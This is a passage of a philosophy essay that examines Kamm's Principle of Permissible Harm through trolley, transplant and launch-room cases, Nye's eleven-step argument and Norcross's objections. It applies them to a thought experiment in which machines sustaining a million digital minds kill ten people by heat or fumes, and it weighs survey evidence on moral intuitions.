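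In the valley, Save would require an engineer to kill ten people to save a million existing minds, if the sacrifice to him was not too great. It wouldn't matter whether he killed them with heat, with fumes or by taking their organs. Save wouldn't allow him to kill anyone to create new minds, because nobody dies when a mind is never created. But once the minds existed, Save would protect people only while they outnumbered the minds in danger, and minds are easy to copy. A defender of Kamm could say that inviolability is valuable because it protects a person however many others are in danger. The minds facing deletion might reply that their own inviolability doesn't keep them running.

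Woollard's later argument that people's bodies belong to them may be a better basis for a constraint. But fumes and heat both damage the victim's body, so the argument gives him a reason to object to both, but no reason to object more to the fumes.

### Substitution and subordination

If inviolability were all that mattered, nobody would be allowed to turn the trolley, since people would be even more inviolable if turning it were wrong. Kamm therefore needs to explain why some ways of killing a person are compatible with respect for him. She suggests that the person killed is substituted for others in the permissible cases but subordinated to them in the impermissible ones.

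Kamm is describing a relation among the people whose lives are at stake, which she distinguishes from each person's relation to the agent. The one man dies because the threat has moved away from the five, whether the driver or a bystander turns the trolley. His relation to the five is the same in both cases, so Kamm thinks either agent may turn it. By the same reasoning, the relation between the people who die and the minds need not depend on whether the operator or a passing engineer starts the valley's machines.

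Subordination can take two forms. In Transplant, the surgeon treats the healthy man as something useful to her patients. In the Gas Case, the sixth patient is of no use to anyone, but the staff treat his life as less important than their use of the gas. The man on the side track seems to suffer neither, because he takes the place the five would have had in front of the trolley.

That description doesn't fit all the cases in which Kamm permits harm. Nye points out that she also thinks a bystander may move five people out of a trolley's way when they will then tumble down a hill and crush somebody. The victim isn't in the position the five were in, because no trolley is coming towards him. Similarly, the ten in Heat aren't in the position the minds were in, because the heat comes from the minds' machines and didn't threaten the minds first. If Heat is a case of substitution, "substitution"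 has to mean something broader, perhaps that the ten die because other individuals are alive and not because some object is used.

Norcross objects that the man on the side track is in no different a position. It's permissible to kill him only because this achieves a good for the five, so any account of why his death is acceptable has to mention them. A defender could grant this about the justification but reply that the bystander, unlike the surgeon, doesn't need his victim to be there. This reply works for Transplant, and so for Scanning, but not for the Gas Case or Exhaust, where nobody needs the victims. Kamm's explanation of those two cases depends on what she says about tools.

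### The tool and the power station

Kamm explains this with the Trolley Tool Case, in which a trolley can be turned onto one person to save a tool that many people need to survive. She thinks nobody may turn it. If turning it were permissible, she says, that would mean "that the many people are transmitting their importance to the tool". An object would then rank above a person because it is useful to others. She thinks this would subordinate him to those others, even though nobody uses him.

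This would explain her verdict on a flood that threatens the valley's generators. No engineer would send the water towards ten homes to save turbines for their own sake, or to keep a shopping street lit. If he may do so because a million minds need the turbines, then that need gives the turbines priority over ten people.

Norcross thinks the argument applies to both sides. If a tool only gave people some enjoyment, anyone would turn the trolley onto an empty track to save it. If a man is standing on that track, his presence makes turning the trolley wrong. He affects how we may treat the tool just as the many do, so if anybody is transmitting importance, he is too, though he has less to transmit. In the valley, the engineer may not send the water into a field he could otherwise have flooded, because of the ten.

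The two effects aren't quite alike, though. Flooding the field is wrong because the ten are in it and would drown. The minds aren't in the generators, and they matter to what happens to the generators only because they need the power. This difference is real, but it's less clear that it should decide who lives, since the minds would die without the generators just as surely as the ten would drown in the flood.

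Nye challenges the same point with a rescue case. A child and a syringe of serum that would save five people have fallen into the water, and a rescuer can reach only one. Nye thinks the rescuer may obviously save the serum, and that this doesn't insult the child, because the rescuer cares about the serum only because he cares about the five. If it's wrong for a bystander to turn a trolley away from the serum and onto the child, that may be because killing is harder to justify than failing to save. We could then say that the child has been subordinated, but only because we had already decided that the bystander wrongs him, so subordination wouldn't explain why turning the trolley is wrong.

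Kamm doesn't think a person's usefulness always counts, even in rescues. In an interview, *Frances Kamm* (Voorhoeve, 2009), she considers whether to give an organ to a doctor, who would go on to save five people, or to a janitor. She thinks the doctor should not have priority. But she also imagines having several organs to give away. Most of them could save five people across a river, which she is too weak to cross. One of the two patients on her side would be strong enough after a transplant to carry the organs over. Kamm thinks she may favour this patient, because the patient would help distribute the organs she has to give.

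Serum is itself something to distribute, so Kamm might agree with Nye about the syringe without agreeing that usefulness always counts. A power station is harder to classify. A crew with one boat might have to choose between saving ten people and saving a generator. The generator is like the doctor if it will help the minds in a way unrelated to the crew's supplies. It is more like the patient who carries the organs if the crew also has fuel for the minds and needs the generator to turn it into electricity. It would be strange if this difference settled whether the ten had been treated as less important than a machine.

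### Resisting a harm that others may cause

Kamm thinks the man on the side track may send the trolley back, even towards a driver who had a duty to turn it. He can recognise that the driver acted permissibly and still resist. Even if harming him is permissible, it doesn't follow that he owes the others his life, and this also distinguishes him from a mere resource.

In Heat, the ten might be permitted to close the vents that carry hot air into their street, since they would be sending back a danger that came from the machines. This might be so even though the machines would then overheat and a million minds would die. Kamm adds that people may resist "at least in certain ways", so the permission probably wouldn't extend to killing someone else to reach the vents. But the minds might also be permitted to force the vents open again, since they too are trying to stay alive. Each side would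 then be permitted to act in a way that would kill the other.

A government would have good reason to prevent this, and Kamm mentions the draft as a case in which people ordinarily may not resist. A state may draft someone who wouldn't volunteer and has no duty to. If the valley's citizens had agreed to decide by lot which district would take the heat, the people in that district might be in a similar position. A private operator who pointed the vents at their street could not claim this authority. Even under a fair lottery, certain death would be a greater sacrifice than most drafts require, since they expose soldiers only to a risk of death.

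The ten may also resist in Exhaust, but there they should be able to expect more help. An impartial passer-by who closed the vents in Heat would redirect a threat from ten people to a million minds, which Kamm's principle would not allow. If he shut down the generators in Exhaust, he would stop an operator from impermissibly killing people. So the causal route could matter to a victim before he dies, because it affects whether strangers should take his side. However, this consequence is only as reasonable as Kamm's principle, and the minds would die in both cases if the passer-by intervened.

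### The launch room

Norcross accuses people like Kamm of replacing concern for how people fare with concern for "the causal mechanics of how they fare", which he calls a fetish. In his example, a meteor is about to kill a great many people, and a missile can divert it if someone presses the launch button at noon. An accident in the launch room has killed one of the two scientists and left the other unconscious. A general outside can throw in a grenade, and the blast will push the dead scientist's body onto the button but also kill the unconscious scientist.

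The unconscious man's death doesn't help launch the missile, so a simple ban on using people as means would let the general throw the grenade. Then the general learns that a safety device blocks the launch if it detects a living person in the room. The man's death is now necessary for the launch, so the ban forbids throwing the grenade. Norcross finds it incredible that the wiring of a launch button could settle whether the general may save all those people.

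Kamm's principle seems to forbid the grenade with or without the safety device, because the grenade is a mere means and kills directly. Norcross therefore adds a version in which the blast shakes down part of the roof, which kills the man. Here Kamm's verdict could also depend on the safety device. Her principle forbids the grenade if the device is present, because the man's death is then itself a means to the launch. Without the device, the death looks like the kind of indirect harm that she may permit.

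Permissibility can sometimes reasonably depend on a mechanism, such as whether a gun is loaded. With the safety device, the general needs the unconscious man to die. If the man survived the first grenade, the general would have to make sure that the next one killed him. Without the device, the general could be glad that the man was alive and send for a doctor. Someone who wants to be useful to others only on his own terms could reasonably care about this difference. But this defence works only when a victim's death is needed, as in Scanning. It doesn't distinguish Exhaust from Heat, because the operators in both cases would be equally glad if the ten survived.

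Another of Norcross's examples concerns substitution. A trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander turns it towards three. He then finds that he can turn it again, towards one. Kamm thinks he may not, although he would have been permitted to turn it towards the one immediately if a single turn had been enough. She holds that the one was not originally within the trolley's reach, so the second turn would subordinate him to the three. Everyone Norcross described the case to, including committed nonconsequentialists, thought the second turn was obviously permissible. Norcross also asks what would happen if somebody tied the two levers together, so that one pull made both turns. On Kamm's view, an engineer in the valley who had sent a flood from the minds' machines towards thirty people might have to let them drown even if he then discovered a channel leading to only ten, and few of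 the thirty would feel that this respected anyone's status.

Kamm's exception for indirect harm is also hard to explain in terms of subordination, as Woollard observes. Nye quotes Kamm as conceding something similar. If we shouldn't cause even an indirect harm except for a greater good, then the greater good seems to raise the importance of the means in that case too. Nye thinks this test would condemn far too much. We shouldn't normally leave a drowning man to die if we could easily save him, but we may do so to save five others. By the same test, their importance would raise our choice to row towards them above the life of the man we leave.

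### From the trolley to the transplant in eleven steps

Nye's main argument is that the trolley and transplant cases do not differ in any morally important way. He starts with a trolley that an agent can turn from five children onto one, and changes one detail at a time until the agent is a surgeon removing the one child's organs. He argues that each change is as morally irrelevant as the child's skin colour.

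| Step | How the agent saves the five and kills the one |
|---|---|
| 1 | A switch takes a piece of track out of the trolley's path, and the same piece leads a second trolley to the child |
| 2 | A button does this with two different pieces of track |
| 3 | The second trolley stands still until the button starts it |
| 4 | A button drops some bombs on a missile aimed at the five and others on the child's house, where vibrations set off chemicals that kill him |
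| 5 | The bombs that fall on the house crush the child themselves |
| 6 | A single bomb destroys the missile and kills the child |
| 7 | Bombs explode over a hospital. The missile's crew surrender because they wrongly believe that a different child is inside |
| 8 | The crew surrender because they know that this child is inside |
| 9 | The crew surrender when they see the child's dead body |
| 10 | The missile shuts down if the child's organs are missing, so the agent shoots them to pieces |
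| 11 | The agent transplants the child's organs into the five |

Nye tests a step by adding another option. If a constraint separates two neighbouring cases, an agent should be willing to kill two children in the permitted way to avoid killing one other child in the forbidden way. At step 5, he would have to tell the parents of the two that he killed both because vibrations and chemicals would kill them, whereas his bombs would have crushed the one child directly. Nye thinks nobody could seriously defend this.

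Some moral distinctions still seem reasonable under this test. Nye describes a surgeon whose drugs can save either five children or two others. She could give the drugs to the two, then kill a healthy child for organs to save the five. It seems right to give the drugs to the five and let the two die, and she could tell the two children's parents that the alternative was to kill somebody. Nye takes this to support a distinction between killing and failing to save, but he finds nothing comparable within his eleven steps.

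He also considers whether small differences at each step might add up to a large one. If so, at least one step should account for at least an eleventh of the total. But he thinks no step could justify exposing a second child to an extra one-in-eleven risk of death, or taking seven of that child's remaining seventy-seven years.

Kamm's principle is most open to objection at step 5. She could permit some of the earlier killings as indirect harm, because the second trolley and the chemicals were already there. Once the agent's own bombs crush the child, the harm is direct and comes from a mere means. So she would be drawing the line at a point where she admits the idea of subordination gives her little help.

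Someone can reject the argument without knowing which step is wrong. If she were 90 per cent sure of each of the eleven steps, and her doubts about them were independent, she should be only about 31 per cent sure that all of them were right (0.9<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.31). Her confidence that the trolley case differs from the transplant case could reasonably be higher than that. But this reply gives her no reason to think Kamm has identified the difference correctly.

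Nye's test also applies to the valley case. Suppose functionalism is true and a million existing minds will die unless an engineer starts one of two reserve systems. Heat from the processors in one system will kill twenty people. The other system has cooler processors, but fumes from its generators will kill ten different people. If Heat is permissible and Exhaust isn't, the engineer may choose only the system that kills twenty. The Principle of Secondary Permissibility doesn't make the other system permissible, because the ten would not otherwise suffer anything worse. The families of the twenty could fairly ask why a distinction between processors and generators justified killing their relatives. This is probably the hardest case for anyone who wants Kamm's principle to treat Heat and Exhaust differently.

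Nye leans towards saying that nobody may turn the trolley, rather than concluding that the surgeon may take the organs. On the view he favours, benefits do less to justify an act when they come at somebody else's expense, and the five would gain at the expense of the child on the side track. This would make Heat as hard to justify as Exhaust, and a person in the valley would have no reason to prefer one death to the other. But Nye's constraint isn't absolute, since he thinks it hard to deny that an agent may kill one innocent person to save billions. He leaves the threshold vague. A million minds for ten deaths is 100,000 lives for each death, and he doesn't say whether that would be enough.

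### What people say about the cases

Both sides in this dispute appeal to judgments about cases, so the reliability of those judgments matters. Norcross's classroom results give some reason to doubt it. In the case of the man on skates, hearing two extra options, one that would have killed three people and one that would have killed two, led students to be more willing to sacrifice him. Norcross chose at random which half of each class heard these options, though he doesn't report how many students took part.

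A similar effect could matter in the valley. People might accept a plan to run deadly generators if they see it beside two plans that would kill more people, even though they would have rejected it on its own.

Larger surveys confirm that people distinguish the standard cases. John Mikhail, whose figures Nye cites, found that 92 per cent of a diverse group thought the transplant wrong and 90 per cent thought it permissible to turn the trolley. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) found that 81 per cent approved of turning the trolley in the standard case and 72 per cent approved in the Loop Case. The Loop Case result fits Kamm's view better than it fits a simple ban on using people as means. But 51 per cent approved of pushing a man in front of the trolley, which Kamm thinks is wrong.

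*The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 results from about 24,000 participants. People judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. The average difference was about 0.9 standard deviations when separate groups judged the two kinds of harm, but its size depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal contact. This influence of personal contact fits poorly with Kamm's view that toppling a man onto the track by pressing a button is just as wrong as pushing him by hand.

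However, these studies mostly compare harm as a means with harm as a side effect, whereas Kamm designed her principle to distinguish two kinds of side effect, as in the Gas Case and the ordinary trolley case. The surveys are therefore more relevant to Scanning than to the difference between Heat and Exhaust. A better test of that difference would hold personal contact and the number of deaths constant and vary only whether the harm came from the removal of a threat or from a mere means.

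Kamm wouldn't let such a survey settle the matter. She tells Voorhoeve that she has no considered judgment about a case until she has imagined it almost as a visual experience, down to which way the side track runs. Someone answering an online questionnaire may do much less. But Kamm grants that even her considered judgment may still be wrong, and expertise may not be much protection against error. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

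Even a stable judgment that nearly everybody shared could have a misleading source. Nye suggests that most of his eleven changes make the killing more noticeable compared with the rescue, and that in real life they would also make the rescue less likely to succeed. People may respond to these features even when they are told that the rescue is certain to succeed. Similar features could influence judgments about the valley cases. Ten people choking on smoke from a chimney are easier to picture as victims than ten who collapse on a hot day near a computer building, and many readers will have that picture in mind when they compare Exhaust and Heat, before they consider what causes the minds' good and what constitutes it.
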